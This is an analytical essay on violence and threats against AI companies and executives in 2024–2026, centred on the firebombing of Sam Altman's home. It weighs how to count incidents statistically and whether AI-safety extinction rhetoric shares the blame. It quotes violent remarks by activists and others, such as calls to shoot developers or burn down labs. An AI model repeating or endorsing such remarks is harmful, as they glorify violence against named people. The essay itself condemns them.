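Vendors' counts of online threats have the same problem and some of their own. A vendor that doubles the number of forums it scans will probably find more threats, and one angry post that 500 people copy may count as one threat or as 501. "Someone should burn that place down" might be a joke, a wish or a plan, and software has to classify it. Vendors also sell protection against the danger they are measuring. Their figures may be honest, but a reader needs to know what each vendor counted and whether it counted the same way the year before.

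The largest rise was in the number of local groups opposing data centres. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition in the United States, went from counting 396 groups to counting 833. This is good evidence that organised opposition has grown, but it isn't evidence about violence, because a typical group worries about water, electricity bills or noise, and works through petitions and planning meetings. It's also unclear whether more groups would lead to more attacks or fewer. A larger movement may contain more people capable of violence, but it also gives angry people a lawful way to act.

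Surveys show a smaller change. A Stanford report that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites found that 52% of people across the countries surveyed were nervous about AI products in 2025, up two percentage points from the year before. An increase that small could not explain a large rise in violence, and almost no one who is nervous about AI becomes violent because of it.

Any rise that remained after these checks would be easier to interpret alongside trends in threats to other public figures and the growth of the companies. The US Capitol Police investigated 9,474 threats and concerning statements against members of Congress, their families and their staff in 2024, up from 7,501 in 2022. If threats to AI executives grew at a similar pace, the cause might be a general increase in threats to public figures and have little to do with AI. Company growth matters because an AI company that doubles its staff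 and its users will probably receive threats from more people. Its security team has to deal with the total, but threats per employee are a better measure of each employee's risk.

The documented incidents from 2024 to 2026 include only one clear attack on a frontier AI company or its staff, if the firebombing and the attempt on OpenAI's headquarters count as a single episode. It happened in 2026, but a single event placed at random in the three years would fall in the last one about a third of the time.

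Even that total depends on the rules for counting. Counting places rather than attackers gives two attacks on the morning of 10 April. Adding the gunfire makes three for the month, and adding the councilman's home makes four. A writer who states the rule could therefore honestly report one attack or four from the same facts.

### How much one doubtful case can matter

An illustration with invented figures shows why the rule matters so much when numbers are small. Suppose one serious incident a year is normal for the industry, and that incidents occur independently of each other. Some years will then have more than one by chance, in the proportions given by a standard formula for rare events, the Poisson distribution:

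- no incidents in about 37% of years
- one in about 37%
- two in about 18%
- three or more in about 8%

Now suppose a year brings three reported incidents, one of them a gunshot of unknown purpose. If all three count, the year is fairly unusual, since three or more occur by chance in only about 8% of years. If the gunshot turns out to be unrelated to the company, two incidents remain. Few people would call that a trend, since two or more occur by chance in about 26% of years.

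Suppose the rate is either still one incident a year or has tripled to three. A year with exactly three incidents is about 3.7 times as likely under the higher rate, which is modest evidence of a rise. A year with exactly two is only 1.2 times as likely, so reclassifying one incident removes nearly all the support for the claim that the danger has grown.

The 8% figure also makes a bad year seem more surprising than it should, because people usually start looking for a trend after noticing a bad year. Over ten years at a steady rate of one incident a year, the chance that at least one year has three or more is about 57%. The formula assumes that incidents are independent. If one widely reported attack prompts another, incidents will bunch together and bad years will be more common still.

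A real rise can also be hard to detect when incidents are few. If the true rate doubled from one a year to two, only about 32% of years would have three or more incidents. A quiet year after April 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that the danger had passed.

Improving how incidents are counted would help more than improving the formulas. Before the year begins, researchers could decide what counts as a serious incident and which attackers and targets to include, then publish the total with and without doubtful cases such as the gunshot. If they decide afterwards, researchers who already believe there is a trend will tend to include those cases, and skeptics will tend to exclude them.

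## Whether the incidents count against the AI safety movement

Sam Kirchner and Daniel Moreno-Gama both believed that AI could soon wipe out humanity, and some critics hold the AI safety movement partly responsible for what the two men allegedly did. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, made this argument about Kirchner in her Techdirt essay, writing that talk of "imminent doom" fosters conditions in which vulnerable people can become dangerous.

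More influential people repeated the argument after the firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" should look hard at "what they have helped incite", according to a Washington Post story that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the attack "the predictable endpoint of an ideology backed by billions" in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*.

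The argument has four premises:

1. The suspects feared that AI would destroy humanity.
2. They took that fear, or its urgency, from the safety movement.
3. The message made violence more likely.
4. The people who spread it therefore share responsibility and should speak differently.

Critics disagree about how much the movement should change the way it talks about AI risk. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a commentator who wants people to stop "promoting the idea of AI ending humanity" altogether. Mowshowitz, who fears that outcome himself, regards this as a demand for censorship. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) accepts that AI safety raises legitimate questions and objects only to the apocalyptic framing. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that some of the conversation was "not necessarily responsible",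 according to Fortune (2026).

### What the suspects feared

The table sorts nine reported threats and attacks by apparent motive. It counts the events at Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters on 10 April as one attack.

| Apparent motive | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Fear of human extinction | Kirchner's reported threat to OpenAI; the attack of 10 April |
| Opposition to a data centre | Shots at an Indianapolis councilman's home |
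| Harm to AI's users | Message to Claude about bombing Anthropic |
| Personal grievance | Job applicant's threat to the children of Anthropic staff; customer's message about a pistol |
| Unknown | Gunfire near Altman's home; man in Anthropic's lobby; message to Claude about a rifle |

Fear of extinction explains at most two of the nine incidents. One of those two is the only clear attack on a frontier AI company, so the premise holds for the most important case but not for the incidents as a group.

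Some critics make the group look more uniform than it is. Tan attributes the Indianapolis shooting to the same ideology as the firebombing, though the note left at the shooting mentioned only data centres, which many people oppose for local reasons. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* attributes the 12 April gunfire to the movement's followers, but police have announced no motive. Gizmodo reported that the two people arrested had left jail while the investigation continued.

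Weiss-Blatt also cites the Zizians and the killings linked to them. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) writes that the group's leader came to see AI as a threat and embraced violence to stop it. But the dead include a landlord and a Border Patrol agent, so fear of AI does little to explain the choice of alleged victims.

Moreno-Gama's fear is unusually well documented because he gave a recorded interview in late January 2026, about ten weeks before the attack. When the interviewer, Andy Mills, asked whether he mainly feared economic disruption, an AI dictatorship or extinction, he chose extinction ("definitely the latter"), according to a transcript of The Last Invention's *Sam Altman's Attacker, In His Own Words* (2026). He did not object to chatbots or to AI for scientific discovery, and called himself an "AI safetyist" rather than an anti-AI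 activist. His lawyers say he was psychotic by April, which could have changed how he held the belief, but he already held it in January.

### How close each man was to the movement

News stories often describe a suspect as "linked to" a group, which can mean anything from running the group to watching one of its videos. The degree of affiliation matters because it determines what the group could have done.

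| Degree | What the person does | What the group controls |
|---|---|---|
| Founder or leader | Sets the message and the tactics | Who leads it and what it says in public |
| Member | Works on campaigns or holds a post | Training, discipline and expulsion |
| Forum user | Posts in a space that anyone can join | Rules, warnings and bans |
| Reader or viewer | Follows books, videos or interviews | Only the wording of the message |

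Kirchner was a founder of Stop AI and helped lead it for most of its existence, so the group can't deny its connection to him, even though it expelled him days before OpenAI locked its offices. PauseAI can more credibly distance itself from him, because Holly Elmore of PauseAI US had removed him over his wish to break the law.

He was a senior figure who helped spread the movement's message, which complicates the idea that he took it from the movement. He told an interviewer that extinction was "the primary emotional thing driving us". His co-founder, Guido Reichstadter, wrote in September 2024 that if the world treated AI developers in proportion to the danger they posed, many "would have a bullet put through their head". Weiss-Blatt quotes this in her essay, and it is better evidence for her argument than any forecast of extinction, because a leader of a group that claimed to be nonviolent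 was describing the killing of developers as a reasonable precaution. In an April 2026 post on X, which Goldman quotes, Stop AI wrote that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements". That may be a tacit admission that earlier statements had fallen short.

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) gives the fullest account of Moreno-Gama's contact with the group. He joined its public chat server on Discord about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators judged one ambiguous and warned him. PauseAI says that he attended no events, took part in no campaigns, had no role in the group and received no support from it. It banned him after news of the attack.

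Discord also banned him, citing "off-platform behavior", according to Lozano and Oyekanmi. That means conduct outside Discord, so the ban doesn't show that his messages broke its rules.

Tan calls him a PauseAI "member" who held "six community roles". This seems to contradict PauseAI's claim that he had no role, but Tan and PauseAI may be using the word differently. On Discord, a role is a label attached to an account. It can give someone a moderator's powers or just record a country or an interest, and many servers let users pick their own. Tan does not name the six roles. PauseAI's statement is misleading if one of them was a moderator's role, but accurate if they were only labels for a region or a hobby. Discord also calls everyone on a server a "member", whether or not they have done anything for the group that runs it.

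PauseAI has an interest in minimising the connection, and its account became harder to check when a moderator began deleting the messages after the ban. PauseAI says that deleting them was its standard process, and that it stopped the moderator when it realised investigators might need them. Tan also alleges that moderators had earlier deleted another user's complaint about violent rhetoric on the server instead of acting on it. PauseAI does not address that allegation in its statement.

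Moreno-Gama apparently believed he had joined PauseAI. He told Mills that he had talked about AI so much that his mother suggested he find an organisation, and that he then joined PauseAI in 2024. Elmore told Goldman that Moreno-Gama never got further in the process of becoming a volunteer, and that the server belonged to the global group rather than to hers. He could fairly be described as a user of PauseAI's forum who considered himself part of the cause. Some commentators unfairly called him a PauseAI activist. The Decoder added the group's denial to *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) on 12 April.

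He also posted on Stop AI's forum. According to Stop AI, he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" He got a firm yes and stopped posting.

Moreno-Gama was much more deeply involved as a reader and viewer. He told Mills that he was persuaded by Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, by Connor Leahy of ControlAI, and above all by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. He said he had hoped Yudkowsky was wrong, but found that opponents rarely engaged with the core arguments.

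So there is good evidence that he took his fear of extinction from the movement, but much less that he took the idea of violence from it. None of the three men he named advocates attacks on AI companies. Longview Investigations reported that when a reporter for the podcast asked him to explain his question about violence, he said he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of the UnitedHealthcare killing. In the interview, Moreno-Gama said that people should not take the remark too literally, and that he disagreed with what Mangione did but found it interesting that many people were able to excuse it.

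### Whether the message makes violence more likely

Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise "young, anxious followers" even without a call for violence. This is plausible, because a person who thinks everyone they love is about to die has more reason than others to do something desperate.

Testing whether the warnings make people violent would require comparing rates of violence in two groups of similar age, mental health and isolation, only one of which had heard the warnings. Nobody has published such a comparison for AI, and it would need a huge number of people because attacks are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 million people follow the warnings closely, and that 1 in 10 million people like them would attack a public figure in any given year even without the warnings. Exactly one of the 5 million would then attack in about 30% of years. If the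 warnings doubled the risk, that figure would be about 37%. A single attack is almost as likely either way, so it is very weak evidence about whether the warnings are dangerous.

Comparing followers with everyone else would not settle the matter either, because people choose what to watch. Someone already in despair may look for the bleakest predictions. Mowshowitz notes that nobody knows how much the rhetoric affected Moreno-Gama and how much he was drawn to the server because of who he already was.

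*Fueling the Fire* (2014), an experimental study by the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe, found that mildly violent metaphors in political messages increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. This suggests that wording can strongly affect a few people while barely affecting the rest. But approving of violence in a survey is very different from committing it, and the finding may not apply to forecasts of extinction, which are not violent metaphors.

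Abrams, a researcher at George Washington University's Program on Extremism, argues that apocalyptic beliefs make people more willing to take risks and support extreme acts. She cites the Islamic State and white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse. Both examples are violent movements, so they can't show how often such beliefs lead to violence. Jehovah's Witnesses have expected the end of the world for more than a century, yet they refuse military service. Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. A belief that common can't be enough on its own to make people violent.

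The Islamic State's leaders also ordered their followers to kill, whereas the leaders of the AI safety movement tell theirs not to. A movement's stance on violence may matter more than its predictions about the future.

PauseAI argues that organised campaigning makes violence less likely. Without it, the group writes, there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Their argument is as plausible as Weiss-Blatt's claim and no better tested. Both could be true, since a frightening message might push a few people towards violence while a well-run group dissuades some of them. Moreno-Gama had found two groups that offered peaceful activities, but he apparently never took part in any.

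The message may also affect whom people attack more than whether they attack. A troubled young man who had never heard of Yudkowsky might have become fixated on a politician or a celebrity. The total violence would then be the same, but Altman would have been safer. Company leaders can therefore reasonably object to rhetoric that singles them out, even if it creates no additional attackers.

### Causing, inciting and foreseeably contributing

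Even if the warnings made the attack on Altman's home more likely, it would be unclear how much blame the people who gave them deserve, because "responsible" can mean several things.

A statement is a cause of an attack if the attack would not have happened without it. This test is too broad to establish blame. Moreno-Gama told Mills that he first became curious about AI when ChatGPT came out and he used it to cheat on schoolwork. By the same test, OpenAI may have helped to cause the attack on its chief executive by releasing ChatGPT.

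Krishnan used the word "incite", but inciting violence means urging people to commit it, and a prediction that AI will kill everyone does not do that. Tan's main example is Yudkowsky, who he says "called for airstrikes on data centers". In a 2023 article for *TIME*, Yudkowsky proposed an international ban on training very powerful AI systems and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) defends the proposal by arguing that people can avoid a state's force by obeying laws announced in advance, whereas a man with a firebomb gives them no such choice. Calling for a treaty that armies would enforce is no more an incitement to arson than calling for a law that police would enforce, though readers may still think the proposal reckless, since a strike on another country's territory could start a war.

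Tan writes that a spokesperson for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, said on camera that people should "burn down" the labs, and that a PauseAI leader said an Anthropic researcher "deserves whatever is coming to her". If Tan quotes them fairly, believing that AI threatens human extinction does not excuse the remarks. However, nothing published so far indicates that Moreno-Gama had heard either one.

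The remaining possibility is that the movement foreseeably contributed, by taking a risk it could have predicted. The movement can't plausibly say that nobody warned it of this risk, because in December 2024 Weiss-Blatt publicly asked whether Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber", a reference to Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with mail bombs in a campaign against modern technology.

But it isn't always wrong to risk a harm you foresee. Suppose an engineer warns a town that its dam is about to burst, and a frightened resident attacks the dam's owner. If the dam is dangerous, the engineer was right to speak, even if he knew somebody might overreact. If he knew the dam was sound, he deserves some of the blame. If he had good evidence but turned out to be wrong, most people would excuse the warning unless he had overstated his certainty.

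The case against the movement therefore depends on whether AI might kill everyone, and the incidents are not evidence either way. Weiss-Blatt calls the talk of extinction "misleading", so in her view the warnings do harm and little good. Yudkowsky thinks building superintelligence would probably cause extinction, and he argues that how "any madman" might react should not decide what people may say about a danger to everyone. Both conclusions follow fairly well from what each writer believes about AI, which is why arguing about the firebombing rarely changes anyone's mind.

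The truth of a warning does not justify every way of giving it. An engineer who warns that a dam will fail tells the town nothing more about the dam by calling its owner a mass murderer. Mowshowitz applies much the same test to his own side. He thinks people who believe that building superintelligence would kill everyone should say so and give their estimate of the probability. He wants them to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", or saying that the companies brought violence on themselves, even if they think it is accurate. Stop AI failed this test when it described its blockades as an attempt to slow OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone". Most people think it is right to use force against somebody who is committing a murder, so calling AI development attempted murder gives people a justification for violence that a forecast does not.

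Distinguishing talk of certain doom from talk of risk, as critics often do, may help less than they expect. Moreno-Gama used both. In January he wrote that extinction was "nearly certain", according to Tan, but he told Mills that most people would refuse to cross a bridge with a 25% chance of collapsing. Lowering the estimate would not reassure someone who simply multiplies deaths by probability, because a 25% chance of killing 8 billion people gives 2 billion expected deaths, and a 1% chance still gives 80 million.

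Predicting that an AI catastrophe is near may be more dangerous than predicting that it is likely, because a short deadline makes slow, peaceful methods look useless. In December 2025 Moreno-Gama wrote on PauseAI's server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A campaigner who expects superintelligence within three years can't hide that without misleading people, but can at least explain what someone could usefully do in that time and why an attack wouldn't help.

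### Condemnation and its limits

The movement's leaders condemned the firebombing quickly. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI condemned all violence, intimidation and harassment. In his essay, published three days after the attack, Yudkowsky wished for Altman to have no fear of "fire in the night".

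Most of that essay argues that violence would not work. Stopping superintelligence would require a worldwide ban, because a system built in any country could kill people everywhere. If one chief executive stopped, the board would appoint another, and if one company closed, its researchers and chip supply would go to its rivals. Yudkowsky compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would fail however desperate the parent was.

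Tan objects that this kind of restraint is "strategic, not moral". Mowshowitz thinks this is unfair, because people focus on whether violence works only when everyone already agrees it is wrong. Yudkowsky has also written that good ends don't justify such means. Even so, some readers who share his fears were uneasy. One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* asks what the argument would imply if terrorism did work. Another points out that the puppies comparison would not persuade a would-be attacker, who probably thinks Altman is speeding up the race and that removing him would gain time.

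Moreno-Gama's interview supports their concern. Asked in January whether somebody should kill Altman, he said no, because one person would not make much of "a dent" and it was "not practical". Yudkowsky makes roughly the same argument, but it restrained Moreno-Gama for less than three months. In the document that police found on him in April, he wrote that he wanted to set an example for others, so he may have come to think that many attackers could achieve more than one. An argument that depends on consequences can always fail when someone thinks of a new consequence, which makes it easier to get round than the principle that killing people is wrong.

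Violence probably harms the cause, though the evidence is mixed. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of laboratory experiments in which people read news stories about protests. Nonviolent protest made readers somewhat more favourable to the cause, while violent protest had no clear effect. The sociologist Doug McAdam, quoted by KTVZ, said that radical outbursts can make a movement's moderate wing more credible. If he is right, critics may suspect moderates of quietly welcoming an attack, which gives moderates another reason to condemn it plainly.

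In November 2025 Stop AI warned the police and the companies that its own co-founder, Kirchner, might be dangerous, although doing so did some harm to its reputation. A group that wanted violence, or didn't care about it, would have kept quiet. But the warning came after Kirchner had allegedly beaten a colleague. It is evidence that Stop AI acted well in a crisis, but it does not show whether the group's earlier rhetoric helped cause that crisis.

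Stop AI told Moreno-Gama directly that it did not allow talk of violence, and PauseAI's moderators gave him a warning. He had heard that both groups opposed violence, and he allegedly attacked anyway. His case is an exception to the common rejoinder that condemnation never reaches the isolated people who most need to hear it.

The two groups might have learned more by asking questions. When he asked on Stop AI's forum about discussing violence, he got the correct answer and went silent. A reporter who saw the same question asked him what he meant, and he replied with the remark about "Luigi-ing" executives. Volunteer moderators can't be expected to assess every strange post, but a question about violence from a newcomer is rare enough to justify a private conversation. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, told The Washington Post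 that he did not think it appropriate to blame the safety community. He also said that preventing radicalisation had to be "an active, ongoing effort", because people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for permission to take extreme action.

### The executives' own warnings

Defenders of the movement also point out that AI executives have issued the same warnings. Altman and Dario Amodei both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. In the 2015 post that Platformer quoted, Altman wrote that if humans were no longer the fittest species, "we may go away". Abrams includes Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic among the sources of apocalyptic talk, which makes her version of the argument more consistent than Krishnan's.

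This reply doesn't refute the argument. If warnings of extinction make violence more likely, they do so no matter who gives them, and the executives' statements would only add to the number of people responsible. But the reply does make it hard to blame the movement alone or to dismiss the fear as a fringe belief.

An executive usually says that AI could be catastrophic and that his company is trying to prevent it, while a protester outside the same company says that the executive is the person causing the catastrophe. Either message could frighten a listener, but only the protester's identifies somebody to stop. The executive's warning is more persuasive, though, because he seems to be admitting something against his own interest. Executives may have done more to make the danger credible, and protesters more to direct anger at particular people.

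### Jobs, wealth and distrust

Other commentators think the argument about extinction misses the main cause. The AI Daily Brief's *AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026) describes a path from economic pain through perceived inequality to political violence. In *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise—and it's starting to turn violent*, Nolan (2026) points to broad hostility that has little to do with extinction. She cites a Gallup poll in which the share of young people who felt angry about AI rose from 22% to 31% in a year. Gallup attributed the increase to fears about entry-level jobs.

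Nolan also blames the companies' messaging. Executives have told the public for years that AI could cause mass unemployment, and fear has been good marketing. Fortune notes that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. The technology writer Brian Merchant, quoted in The Week, says executives "seem shocked" that people are finally listening.

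These explanations fit Moreno-Gama poorly. He might have had economic worries, but he told Mills that he feared extinction, which is also the subject of the published parts of his document. The explanations fit the public reaction much better. Mowshowitz found that the most alarming support for the attack came from ordinary Instagram users with no apparent interest in extinction, and compared it to the reaction to Brian Thompson's killing. The firebombing and the public support for it therefore need separate explanations. The support could matter more in future if it leads another person to expect admiration.

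The two explanations also suggest different remedies. If fear of extinction is the main danger, the movement's choice of words matters a lot. If the main danger is anger about jobs and wealth, more careful language from PauseAI would do little. Lehane's plan to explain the benefits of AI better might also do little, because people who have lost their jobs want new ones. Mowshowitz expects that, over several years, most concern about AI-related violence will have nothing to do with extinction. The incidents so far are too few to test his forecast, and Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend in AI-related violence of any kind.

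Wider political violence may be part of the explanation too. Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has found that a growing number of Americans tolerate violence against officials or companies for the sake of their beliefs, according to the Post's story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Such a change would make angry movements somewhat more dangerous, whatever their message.

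### Using the attack against lawful critics

PauseAI accused some commentators of exploiting the firebombing to make peaceful advocacy look extremist, and called this "as opportunistic as it is wrong". There was some opportunism, such as a call Mowshowitz describes to end "non-expert activism", which would exclude most of the public from a debate about its future. Such pressure is more serious when it comes from a White House adviser like Krishnan, because the government regulates the companies and, to some extent, the protests.

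But a person with a selfish reason for making an argument may still be right. Weiss-Blatt had been warning about Stop AI for more than a year before the firebombing, so it would be unfair to say she invented the concern to exploit the attack. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, was more careful. He warned Goldman against confusing groups that want regulation with people who want to destroy technology by force. He also said that ignoring people's concerns can breed resentment, and that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups.

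One way to check for bias is to apply the same standard to another cause. Many opponents of abortion sincerely call it murder, and in 2009 one of them shot dead George Tiller, a doctor in Kansas who performed abortions. Anyone who holds peaceful opponents of abortion blameless for Tiller's death needs a reason to judge peaceful opponents of AI more harshly. If they do share the blame, the same strict standard should apply to opponents of AI and to violent language from its supporters. Mowshowitz quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who reported that an investor had called for violence against him.

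On X, some of the movement's opponents also told people who fear extinction that they would be bombing data centres if they were sincere, and called them cowards for condemning the attack. These taunts are hard to reconcile with concern about dangerous rhetoric. Yudkowsky replied that people make them because violence would discredit his side. Whatever the purpose, telling a frightened person that his beliefs require violence is a more direct encouragement to attack someone than forecasting extinction is.
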